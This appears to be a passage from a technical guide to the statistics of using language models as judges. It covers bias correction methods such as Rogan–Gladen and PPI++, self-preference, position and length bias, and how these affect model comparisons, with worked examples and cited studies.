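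Evaluators using Rogan–Gladen can sometimes narrow the interval by choosing how many good and bad answers to label. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten of each, estimate the error rates, and then divide the remaining labels according to this rule:

bad answers / good answers ≈ (1 / raw score − 1) × √(wrong-approval rate / wrong-rejection rate)

If a judge approves 30% of bad answers, rejects 10% of good ones and gives a raw score of 42%, the labeled sample should contain about 2.4 bad answers for every good one. With 200 labels, the evaluator should aim for about 141 bad answers and 59 good ones. If the test set is very large, this split gives an interval of ±10.4 points, compared with ±12.1 for an equal split.

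The rule assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both near 100%, so it is only a rough guide for lenient judges. It also requires answers already known to be good or bad. If 7.5% of answers are bad, finding 100 bad ones by random sampling takes about 1,300 labels. A sample chosen by this rule must also be reweighted before the evaluator can use it for prediction-powered inference, because its share of good answers doesn't match the test set's.

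### High agreement with people doesn't make raw scores safe

Many researchers use human labels only to check a judge. They report that it shows "substantial agreement" with people, then run their statistical tests on the judge's raw scores. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that this produces too many false positives, or apparent differences that aren't real. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". For pass-or-fail scores and Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, some risk remained.

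For example, suppose 80% of the answers from each of two systems are good, and the judge agrees with people on 95% of both sets. If the judge's only mistakes are approving bad answers from the first system and rejecting good ones from the second, the raw scores are 85% and 75%. With 400 answers from each system, this difference would be statistically significant in a standard test (p < 0.001), even though the systems are equally good.

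A judge with less random error may even increase the risk, because a small bias then stands out more clearly from the noise.

Arawjo demonstrates the problem using a real judge that had reached "substantial agreement" with human raters. The hypothetical researchers in the example took sensible precautions, such as combining several judges, validating them on separate data and having two people score a random subset, but they would still have published a difference that didn't exist.

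Arawjo's software package, evalstats, avoids this by applying prediction-powered corrections to nine common statistical tests. It doesn't report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

The squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones, ρ², is a more useful measure than agreement. Arawjo advises using a judge when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not using it when ρ² is below 0.2. The lenient judge of programming feedback agrees with people on 91% of items, mostly because nearly all the items are good, but its ρ² is only about 0.06.

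### How much labelling a judge can save

The value of ρ² also sets a limit on how much human labelling a judge can save. With an unlimited number of verdicts and the best weight, PPI++ multiplies the variance of the human average by 1 − ρ². A labelled sample is then as informative as one that is 1 / (1 − ρ²) times as large:

| ρ² | What 200 labels are worth at most |
|---|---|
| 0.06 (lenient judge of programming feedback) | 212 labels |
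| 0.2 | 250 labels |
| 0.4 | 333 labels |
| 0.5 | 400 labels |
| 0.73 (accurate judge in the earlier table) | about 740 labels |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no other unbiased method can do better for pass-or-fail verdicts. Their proof assumes that the evaluator picks the labelled answers at random and knows nothing about how the judge's errors depend on the question.

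They then showed that if the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. Using the judge then helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels. This limit matters most for new models, which may be better at a task than any available judge.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them bad, and the judge makes 10 mistakes, so that it is right exactly as often as the model. If all its mistakes are wrong approvals, it approves everything and its verdicts are useless. If they are all wrong rejections, it rejects 20 answers, half of them bad. This is the best case for 10 mistakes, and each human label then gives as much precision as 1.8 labels would without the judge. When most answers are good, a lenient judge therefore saves much less labelling than a strict one with the same accuracy.

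The savings were usually smaller in practice. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. The savings stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU, and many on MMLU were far below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts increased the savings, but they remained below two for the strongest models.

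The limit is less strict if judging a task is easier than doing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, each human label can be worth up to four labels. Dorner and colleagues also suggest training a specialised judge where there is enough data, and using judges mainly for weaker models. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each might help, but in their tests of strong models it rarely more than doubled the value of a label.

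PPI++ can do worse than human labels alone, because the evaluator has to estimate λ from the labelled sample, which adds error. Without that error, it would never do worse, because it can set λ to zero. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated the error exactly for small samples and proved that PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the judge and people is above a threshold that depends on the number of labels.

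Rogan–Gladen needs an even better judge. Lee and colleagues compared it with a simple average of the same number of human labels. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, Rogan–Gladen can have lower variance than the human average only when that accuracy is above about 85%. At 90% accuracy, it has lower variance only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%.

None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another test of chatbot answers, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini met it. The saving therefore depends on the task as well as the judge, and a pilot sample is the best way to estimate it.

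### Estimating the quality of a model without new labels

The limits above apply when an evaluator labels some answers from each new model. Jain and colleagues tried to avoid this labelling by using labels from older models to correct the scores of new ones. Each of their 14 judges scored all 14 models, giving 196 raw scores. They modelled every score with the raw-score formula and searched for the 14 true rates, 14 sensitivities and 14 specificities that fitted best.

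Raw scores alone don't determine the true rates, so Jain and colleagues penalized estimates that departed from the true rates and error rates found in the labelled data. They gave the most weight to specificity, where the judges were weakest.

A test of the method used the labels from some of the six labelled models to predict the true rates of the others. With no labels, the largest error averaged 15.8 points. With labels from one model, it fell to about 2.8 points, which was the largest error of the best voting scheme. With labels from five models, it fell to 1.2 points.

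That last figure is less impressive than it sounds. Five of the six models were labelled, which left only one for each test, so the "largest" error was that model's error, averaged over the six possible choices. The models were also similar, with five of the six true rates between 92.8% and 95.4%. Guessing that each model matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of about 2.3 points. The regression roughly halved that error and was about as accurate as an estimate from roughly 300 new human labels.

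The method used about 5,000 existing labels to do this. It may be worthwhile for a developer who already has such labels and needs to assess many new models on the same task. But it assumes that each judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same across models, so it will overestimate a new model whose mistakes are harder to spot.

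## When can a biased judge tell which of two models is better?

When a judge compares two models, its bias cancels out only if it adds the same number of points to both scores. For example, a lenient judge may score both models too high, but the difference between the scores can still be right if both are inflated equally.

Suppose 70% of Model A's answers are good and 65% of Model B's are. The judge approves every good answer. It also approves 20% of A's bad answers, which contain obvious mistakes, and 40% of B's, which are more persuasive. A's raw score is then 76% and B's is 79%. Both scores are too high, and B scores higher even though A is the better model.

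*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows that the error in a measured difference equals the difference between the two scores' errors. When a judge scores model A 6 points too high and model B 14 points too high, the measured difference is off by 8 points, so a true 5-point lead for A appears as a 3-point deficit.

Crayton's experiment compared prompts instead of models, but the problem is the same. Six models answered questions about invented films, cities and scientists, and an automatic scorer, partly based on a language model, flagged unsupported claims. In a balanced sample of 288 responses, the scorer agreed with the reference labels 92% of the time. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompts, although the groups were too small to rule out chance. In a separate test on 300 matched cases, the scorer's rate of unsupported claims was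 9.3 percentage points higher when the follow-up prompt expressed confidence in the model's knowledge than when it neutrally asked the model to reconsider. According to the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, with an interval that included zero. Those labels came from another language model, not from people.

### Bounds on a difference

In the example of Models A and B, the judge never rejects a good answer, so the raw scores are upper bounds. At most 76% of A's answers and 79% of B's are good. To tell which model is better, the evaluator also needs lower bounds.

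If the judge's specificity is at least 60% for both models, the formula from the section on bounds puts A between 60% and 76% and B between 65% and 79%. A's lead could be anything from −19 points (60 minus 79) to +11 points (76 minus 65). We can be sure A is better only if its lower bound exceeds B's upper bound. With a minimum specificity of 60%, A would need a raw score above 87.4%, more than 8 points ahead of B's.

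Evaluators can prove more if they know that the judge has the same error rates for both models. The raw lead is then the true lead multiplied by J, so if J is positive, the true lead is at least as large as the raw lead. For example, if the raw lead is 3 points and J is at least 0.5, the true lead is between 3 and 6 points.

When the error rates differ, the raw lead of A over B has two parts:

raw lead = J × true lead + mismatch

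mismatch = (A's true rate × difference in sensitivity) − (A's share of bad answers × difference in specificity)

Here J is calculated from the judge's performance on B's answers, and each difference is A's rate minus B's. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity each differ by at most 5 points between the models, the mismatch is also at most 5 points. Any raw lead above 5 points then shows that the leading model is truly better, apart from sampling error. In the opening example, the specificities differ by 20 points, so B's 3-point lead doesn't show that B is better.

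### Winning against the bias

A bias can also strengthen a comparison. Suppose Model A always gives shorter answers than Model B, and the judge errs only towards longer answers. The judge may pick B's answer when A's is better, but never the reverse, so every win it gives A is correct. If A wins 55% of the comparisons, it is better in at least 55% of them, however strong the bias. If A wins 45%, its true win rate could be anything from 45% to 100%.

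In the pairwise model of Xu and colleagues, the earlier argument about position bias also applies to length. If a judge prefers a plain answer to an elaborated one more than half the time, the plain answer must be better by enough to outweigh the judge's bias toward longer answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, had a length term of +1.32. If it prefers a plain answer to an elaborated one 55% of the time, the pairwise model implies that an unbiased judge would prefer the plain answer 82% of the time.

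Most judges also make some errors in the other direction. A raw win rate above 50% for A, the model with shorter answers, is still a lower bound on its true win rate if J is positive and the judge misses a better short answer at least as often as a better long one. Under these conditions, the raw and true win rates are equal at a point no higher than 50%, and above that point the true rate is higher. For example, if the judge misses 30% of the better short answers and 10% of the better long ones, a raw win rate of 55% for A means a true win rate of 75%.

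The argument fails if errors in favour of the shorter answer are more common than errors in favour of the longer one. Suppose A gives the shorter answers and is better in only 45% of comparisons. If the judge picks the wrong answer in 5% of the comparisons where A is better and 20% of those where B is better, A wins 54% overall. Even a judge that usually favours elaboration could make errors in this pattern. GPT-4o-mini penalised obvious filler, so it might favour A if B's answers are longer only because of padding.

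An evaluator who doesn't know which error is more common can still use an upper limit on the rate of errors that favour A. If the judge wrongly picks A in at most 10% of the comparisons that B should win, A's raw win rate must exceed 55% to show that A is better in more than half of all comparisons. If the limit is 20%, the win rate must exceed 60%.

It also isn't enough for A's answers to be shorter on average. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons A's answer is shorter in 800 and longer in 200. A wins 440 of the 800 and 160 of the 200, for a raw win rate of 60%. But the judge's bias helps A in the 200, so all 160 of those wins may be wrong. Only the 440 wins with shorter answers are certain, so A's true win rate is at least 44%, which doesn't establish a majority.

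The judge must have no other bias towards A, such as one based on its position, formatting or developer. The evaluator also needs to check the direction of the length bias on the same kind of answers. Soumik found that Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter answers, so if that judge picked the shorter answer, its choice would be consistent with its apparent bias. The sample must also be large enough. A 55% win rate is clearly above half only with at least about 400 independent comparisons.

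### One labelled sample for two models

Human labels can replace these assumptions, but labelling every model's answers is expensive. An evaluator might reduce this expense with the Rogan–Gladen correction by labelling only one model's answers, estimating the judge's error rates from them, and using those rates to correct other models' scores too. Fiedler studied what happens when the error rates differ between models.

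With a shared sample, the correction divides the raw lead by J. This can widen the lead but can't change which model is ahead, as long as the estimated J is positive. If the raw scores are in the wrong order, the corrected scores will be too, with a wider gap. Fiedler shows that switching to prediction-powered inference doesn't help, because an unbiased version that relies on a shared sample turns into the Rogan–Gladen formula.

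Fiedler simulated two models with true rates 5 points apart. The judge was equally accurate on good and bad answers but could be better at grading one model's answers than the other's. One set of simulations kept the difference in J between the models at 0.05 and varied the judge's overall quality. Another fixed J at 0.3 for one model and raised it for the other.

The table applies Fiedler's formulas to two models with true rates of 60% and 65%, so the true lead is 5 points in every row. It assumes unlimited data and a labelled sample from the weaker model only.

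| J on the weaker model | J on the stronger model | Raw lead | Lead after the shared correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.75 | 4.3 points | 6.1 points |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 2.3 points | 7.5 points |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.3 points | 12.5 points |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 6.0 points | 20.0 points |

The same mismatch of 0.05 causes a much larger error when J is low, because the correction multiplies it by 1/J. In Fiedler's simulations, the 95% intervals from the shared correction failed to include the true lead too often, even when J was moderate. Once the difference in J reached 0.3, the shared correction was less accurate than the raw scores.

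Separate labelled samples removed most of this bias, but the Rogan–Gladen intervals became very wide when J was low. With separate samples, the PPI++ intervals contained the true lead about 95% of the time throughout. The simulated data fitted the assumptions of these methods well, so the test favoured them.

### The biology and mathematics tests

Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with an answer key. The judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. A random third of the questions served as the labelled sample and the rest as the test set. For the shared correction, Fiedler used only Qwen's labels, as a developer might when comparing a new model with one already in use.

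On the biology test set, Gemma was right 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%, so Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. Mistral Large approved 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's, which put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened that deficit to 33 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

The mismatch came mainly from a difference in sensitivity. In the labelled sample, Mistral Large approved 98.8% of Qwen's good answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Its specificity was low for both models, at 39.5% for Qwen and 34.8% for Gemma. Fiedler emphasises the low specificity for Gemma, but the difference in sensitivity contributed far more.

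At these error rates, Gemma's true lead would add only 1.8 points to its raw lead, while the mismatch would subtract 17.4. Even a 2-point mismatch would have reversed the order. The predicted raw lead is −15.6 points, close to the actual −12.7, and the remaining gap could be due to chance differences between the labelled sample and the test set. Dividing the actual raw lead by Qwen's J of 0.38 gives about −33 points.

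The warning was visible only to someone who had labels for both models. The judge's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from 0.13 to 0.46. The warning was much weaker in mathematics, where J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The two models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

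The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets. It includes the two other subjects Fiedler tested.

| Subject | True lead | Raw scores | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate Rogan–Gladen | Separate PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
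| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 (−1.4 to +6.4) | +12.6 (−7.1 to +37.4) | −13.0 (−45.7 to +24.5) | +1.1 (−7.7 to +10.3) |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 (+5.6 to +12.8) | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) | +4.4 (−4.9 to +13.3) |

In law, both raw scores were about 39 points too high, so the bias canceled and the difference between them was almost exactly right. This was luck, because with Gemma 4 31B as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 3 four points behind.

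PPI++ with separate samples was the most reliable method across the four subjects. It used no more labels than the shared correction, because Fiedler labelled both models' answers to half as many questions. Rogan–Gladen with separate samples used twice as many labels and still gave intervals too wide to rank the models.

Even PPI++ overstated Gemma's lead in biology, and its interval excluded the true value. When J is close to zero, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human labels, so Gemma probably did unusually well on the labelled questions by chance. Doubling the number of labels gave a similar estimate of 14.2 points.

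For comparisons, Fiedler recommends also reporting the difference in J between the models, with its interval. The mathematics result shows that an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing a sample is safe. Checking the difference requires labels for both models' outputs, which removes much of the saving in labels that a shared sample was meant to provide.

### Judges that favour their own family

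A judge's error rates may differ most between two models when one of them is the judge itself or a closely related model. Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own answers self-preference. Arena (2026), which collects people's votes on pairs of chatbot answers, reports that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people prefer those same responses. Zhu and colleagues found that Qwen tied for first on MT-Bench when it was the judge, but ranked last when the verdicts of five judges were combined.

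In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of answers from nine chatbots. People had also voted on each pair. Han and Kim measured how much more each judge favoured its own developer's models than the voters did, then subtracted the same figure for other developers' models. The table also shows how closely each judge's ranking matched the voters', where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

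| Judge | Preference for its own developer's models | Match with the voters' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +19 points | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +17 points | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +13 points | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | −4 points (could be chance) | 0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −14 points | 0.89 |

Flash-Lite had the strongest self-preference but also produced one of the two best rankings. The voters put models from Google and OpenAI in the top four places, and both Flash-Lite and Haiku favoured those developers more than the voters did. Their biases therefore mostly widened gaps that were already in the right direction. Opus and Sonnet favoured Anthropic's models, which the voters had placed last, and moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth. A judge that ranks one set of models well may not do so for another set with a different order.

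Collecting more verdicts often didn't correct a judge's ranking. For 23 pairs of chatbots with a clear human preference, Han and Kim checked whether up to 100 verdicts per pair were enough for a judge to reliably pick the chatbot people preferred. They weren't enough for 8 of the pairs when Opus was the judge, 6 when Sonnet was and 16 when Luna was. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, which may explain some of its poor results. The human preferences come from votes, which don't measure whether the answers were correct.

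### How much self-preference reflects better answers

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated this justified preference from bias by using maths, factual and coding questions with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others.

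Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55% of the maths comparisons. When it did so and only one of the two answers was correct, its choice was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger models made fewer such mistakes because they gave fewer wrong answers, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to choose their own answer. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem.

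A judge that chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one isn't necessarily favouring itself. If it couldn't solve the question, it may also be unable to recognise a correct solution. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose its own wrong answer more often than the substitute, the difference would be a better measure of self-preference.

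On average, this control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference measured in reproductions of four earlier studies. On factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, but only 0.3 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers 62% of the time, and 19.3 points of that remained after the control. The Qwen2.5-72B result comes from only 50 questions, though other large Qwen models showed a similar excess.

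The remaining excess matters most for rankings. Suppose an evaluator ranks models by win rate against the same opponent. If the judge accepts every model's wrong answers equally often, the gaps between the models shrink but their order stays the same. If it accepts its own wrong answers more often than other models', it can rise in the ranking. But in a direct comparison between the judge and one other model, all of the judge's mistaken votes for itself affect the result, whatever their cause.

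*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a judge can favour models from its own family without recognising their writing. If the judge and another model make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct. Models from the same family often share mistakes, so the judge tends to overstate their accuracy, especially when they are weaker than the judge. It also tends to understate the accuracy of models stronger than itself, because it marks some of their correct answers as wrong. The study recommends using human labels to measure the errors for each pair of judge and model.

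A model's name may not show which other models it is related to. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges also favour related "student" models, which are trained on data that another model wrote. Self-preference also depends on the task. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found little or none when four models revised text to meet checkable instructions.

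An evaluator could leave out comparisons that involve models from the judge's developer, but in Han and Kim's data this would remove 31–63% of the pairs, depending on the judge. It also wouldn't make the judge neutral towards the remaining models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, for example, favoured Anthropic's models by 24.5 points more than the voters did.

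## Which biases can be measured without human labels?

An evaluator can measure a bias without human labels by changing the feature that triggers it while keeping the quality of the answers the same. Position is the easiest case, because the evaluator decides which answer comes first and can swap them. Length is harder because shortening an answer may also make it worse, so a changed verdict could reflect either the judge's bias toward longer answers or a real loss of quality.

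### Showing each pair in both orders

Order swapping, which earlier sections used to detect position bias, can also measure its size. In the pairwise model from the first section, let d stand for everything that favours answer A wherever it appears, and k for the bias towards the first position. The log-odds of a choice are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. For a choice of A, they are

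A shown first: d + k

A shown second: d − k

In the first section's example, the judge preferred A 60% of the time when A came first and 45% when it came second. The log-odds are 0.4 and −0.2. Half their sum is d, which is 0.1, and half their difference is k, which is 0.3, the position bias the example assumed. But d combines a true quality gap of −0.5 with a length bonus of 0.6, and swapping the order can't separate them.

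*The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026) applied the same arithmetic to verdicts on a five-point scale, from +2 for "A much better" to −2 for "B much better". Three judges each saw 500 pairs in both orders. Two leaned towards the second answer by a third of a point, and the third, Nemotron, leaned towards the first by 0.89. These figures are approximate because a judge that already calls A "much better" can't rate it any higher when A moves to the position the judge favours.

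The judges also compared each of 4,000 answers with an identical copy. Nemotron again favoured the first position, by 0.92 on average. The other two declared a tie at least 95% of the time, although swapping the answers' positions had revealed bias in both.

An evaluator who neither swaps nor randomises the order of answers can end up selecting them by position. In one format that Gondara and colleagues tested, the judge compared each pair once, with the earlier-listed answer always shown first. With four answers, Nemotron ranked the first-listed one highest 67.5% of the time, and DeepSeek ranked the last-listed one highest 44.6% of the time. Without position bias, both figures would be about 25%.

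Repeating a comparison in the same order can't reveal position bias. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, ran four small judges at settings that remove randomness. Repeating 100 pairs in the original order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order within each pair changed 19 to 47, depending on the judge.

Even when a judge's verdicts vary by chance, the share that change when the answers are swapped can reveal position bias. Suppose the judge picks its preferred answer with probability p in each run, regardless of order. Two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found that judges from the Gemma 2 family changed their verdict on 78.8% of pairs, so chance alone can't explain it. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would produce the same figure.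 A share below 50% could come from chance or position bias, and the evaluator needs repeated runs with the answers in the same order to tell which.

Position bias can also affect single-answer grading, because a rubric lists its score options and criteria in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that both orders affect the grades, and that models differ in which position in the score list they favor. An evaluator can measure this bias by shuffling the score options and criteria while keeping the answer the same.

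### What to do when the verdict changes

Judges often change their verdict when the two responses are shown in the opposite order. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons on average. When the verdicts differ, an evaluator can average them, call the pair a tie, or drop the pair and count only wins in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends calling it a tie.

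Suppose A wins in both orders in 45 of 100 pairs, B wins in both orders in 25, and the verdict changes with the order in the other 30. Averaging the two orders gives A half a point for each changed pair, so A scores 60%. Counting those pairs as ties also gives 60% if a tie is worth half a point. Dropping them leaves 70 pairs, of which A wins 64%.

If the position bias is constant, all three methods favour the better-liked answer of a pair in the long run, but they misstate the strength of the preference. Suppose an unbiased judge would prefer A 73% of the time (d = 1), and the actual judge has a position bias of 1.36. The actual judge picks A 91% of the time when A comes first and 41% when A comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 66%. This average is always closer to 50% than an unbiased judge's figure would be.

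Counting only wins in both orders gives 88%. If chance errors in the two runs are independent, the odds that A rather than B wins both are

e^(d + k) × e^(d − k) = e^(2d)

The position bias cancels exactly, but the lead is now too large because the exponent is 2d instead of d. To recover the 73%, the evaluator has to average the log-odds instead of the verdicts. This requires many runs of each pair or a model fitted to many swapped pairs, such as the one *BayesJudge* uses for three judges at once.

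The changed pairs can also bound how often the judge would prefer A without position bias. If the judge never errs by chance and its position bias is equally strong in both orders, a verdict that stays the same after the swap is the one it would have given without the bias. In the example with 100 pairs, the judge would therefore prefer A in at least 45 and at most 75. The judge's own preference may still differ from the truth.

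Treating pairs where the judge's verdict changed as ties loses little if the judge was only guessing on them. Shaik and colleagues compared verdicts with known correct answers on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs. The judge's original verdict was right 47–51% of the time on pairs where the verdict changed and 60–69% of the time on the others, so a stable verdict was still often wrong.

Swapping also does little to improve most judges' accuracy. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) averaged the two orders for 18 judges and found a significant gain for only one, Gemini 3 Flash, whose accuracy on JudgeBench rose by 6.1 points.

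Dropping the changed pairs can alter other results, because the remaining pairs aren't a random sample. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave answers from their own model family 6.7 percentage points of extra support when changed pairs counted as ties, and 21.1 points when those pairs were dropped. The first figure may be too low, since counting a pair as a tie hides any family preference on it. The second comes from a different mix of pairs and judges, with many more pairs from the stable Qwen judges than from Gemma. Awuni and colleagues treat the 21.1-point figure as a sensitivity check, not a corrected estimate.

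### When the bias depends on how close the answers are

Even a constant position bias changes more verdicts when two answers are close in quality. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this pattern in more than 150,000 evaluations by 15 judges. Position bias depended strongly on the quality gap and weakly on the length of the prompt's parts. *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) had a model compare pairs of research papers and found that verdicts were slightly more consistent when the papers' review scores were further apart.

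*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) acknowledges that its swap test may have missed a bias because it compared a stronger model with a weaker one.

These findings therefore don't prove that k itself varies. To find out, an evaluator would have to estimate k separately for close and clear-cut pairs.

If k varies, averaging still gives the correct direction for each pair, provided the bias on that pair is equally strong in both orders. The overall win rate is less reliable. Suppose system A's answer is slightly better on 70% of questions (d = 1) and much worse on the other 30% (d = −3). The table shows A's long-run win rate.

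| Judge | Average, or tie worth half a point | Only wins in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| No position bias | 53% | 54% |
| Bias of 2.4 on every pair | 46% | 39% |
| Bias of 2.4 on the close pairs only | 42% | 32% |

An unbiased judge puts A ahead, but both biased judges put it behind. Position bias pulls A's narrow wins towards 50% more than it reduces A's heavy losses, and the effect is greatest when the bias applies only to close pairs. Dropping pairs whose verdict changes when the answers are swapped makes the error worse, because A was slightly better on most of them.

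### Why verdicts can't separate quality from a taste for length

Xu and colleagues prove that pairwise verdicts alone can't reveal a length bias when each answer has its own unknown quality and one fixed length. In the pairwise model, the log-odds of choosing A when it comes first are the quality gap q_A − q_B, plus the length term c × (x_A − x_B), plus the position bias k. Now choose any number t and change every answer's quality and the length bias as follows:

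new quality = q + t × x

new length bias = c − t

The quality difference rises by t × (x_A − x_B) and the length term falls by the same amount, so their total and the prediction for any pair, in either order, stay the same.

In the running example, A is elaborate (x = 1) and B is plain (x = 0). The true quality gap is −0.5 and the length bias is 0.6. Setting t = 0.6 removes the length bias and makes A better than B by 0.1. Setting t = −0.4 raises the length bias to 1.0 and makes A worse than B by 0.9. All three versions predict that A wins 60% of the time when shown first and 45% when shown second, although A is better than B only in the version with t = 0.6.

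Adding more answers doesn't help, because the same change applies to all of them. The verdicts determine only the position bias and each answer's apparent quality, q + c × x, up to a constant shared by all answers.

Xu and colleagues checked this on 48 sets of verdicts from four openly available judges. They fixed the length bias at a series of values, refitted the qualities and the position bias each time, and measured how well the model explained the verdicts. The fit was equally good at every value in all 48 sets. The largest sets had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest but contained no more information about the length bias. The proof already guaranteed this result, so the experiment confirms the calculation more than it adds evidence.

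The test has to refit the qualities whenever it changes the length bias. An earlier version kept them fixed, and the fit became much worse, which wrongly suggested that the bias could be measured from the verdicts.

Statistical software will still report a length coefficient, because analysts usually add a prior, an assumption that makes moderate values more plausible than extreme ones. The prior then chooses among the equally good fits. In the model of Xu and colleagues, the estimate is roughly

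length bias ≈ covariance of apparent quality and length / variance of length

This treats quality and length as unrelated, so any tendency for longer answers to look better counts as bias. Suppose 15 of 30 answers are elaborate and truly better by 1 on average, and the judge has no length bias. With Xu and colleagues' settings, the model would estimate a length bias of 0.99 and remove almost all of the real difference in quality. The length terms reported earlier for fifteen judges depend on the same assumption.

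Learning the strength of the prior from the data only selects a different assumption, so it doesn't solve the problem. Order swapping doesn't solve it either. Across the judges with a strong length bias, a majority vote over both orders found 61% of the five best answers in a set, the same as a simple count of wins.

### Writing the same content twice

The proof fails if two answers have the same quality but different lengths. Xu and colleagues therefore wrote each answer in a short and an elaborate version. When a judge compares the two versions of one answer, the quality terms cancel:

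elaborate version shown first: c + k

elaborate version shown second: c − k

If the elaborate version wins 80% of the time when shown first and 60% when shown second, its log-odds of winning are 1.39 and 0.41. The length bias is half their sum, 0.90, and the position bias is half their difference, 0.49.

The experiment used the same kind of statements and empty clauses as the fifteen-judge test. The judges compared all the answers with each other in both orders. Xu and colleagues analysed the verdicts twice, once giving each version of an answer its own quality and once giving both versions the same quality.

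The table shows how much information the verdicts held about the length bias. Each figure is the difference in natural log-likelihood between the best-fitting and worst-fitting bias values within 1 of the estimate.

| Contents, each in two versions | Comparisons | Separate qualities | Shared quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 240 | 0 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 870 | 0 | 30.8 |
| 25 | 2,450 | 0 | 75.3 |
| 40 | 6,320 | 0 | 172.7 |

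Even 10.8 units means that the verdicts were about 49,000 times as probable under the best value as under the worst. Five times as many contents gave 16 times as much information, because comparisons between different contents also provide information once the model accounts for which answers share a quality.

A strong prior on quality can still distort the estimate of length bias. With 40 contents, a weak prior moved the estimate by an average of 0.09 from its value without a prior, and a strong one by 0.66. This is ordinary shrinkage, which the analyst can reduce by weakening the prior or collecting more data.

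All the new information depends on the assumption that rewriting leaves quality unchanged. If the true length bias is 0.6 and the longer version is better by 0.3, the measured bias will be 0.9. If the extra words make the answer worse, the measured bias will be too low. Zheng and colleagues had a similar problem when testing whether judges favour their own answers, because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

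The assumption is plausible for empty clauses added to a list of facts but doubtful for extra examples added to an explanation, because the examples may help some readers and bore others. The estimate also applies only to the kind of elaboration tested, as GPT-4o-mini's bias against obvious filler showed.

The same design works for other features of presentation. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* added source labels and similar displays to answers without changing their substance, so the correct verdict was a tie. On 200 such pairs, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time. In further variants with only some of the additions, labels resembling a source had the strongest effect, and extra length didn't explain it.

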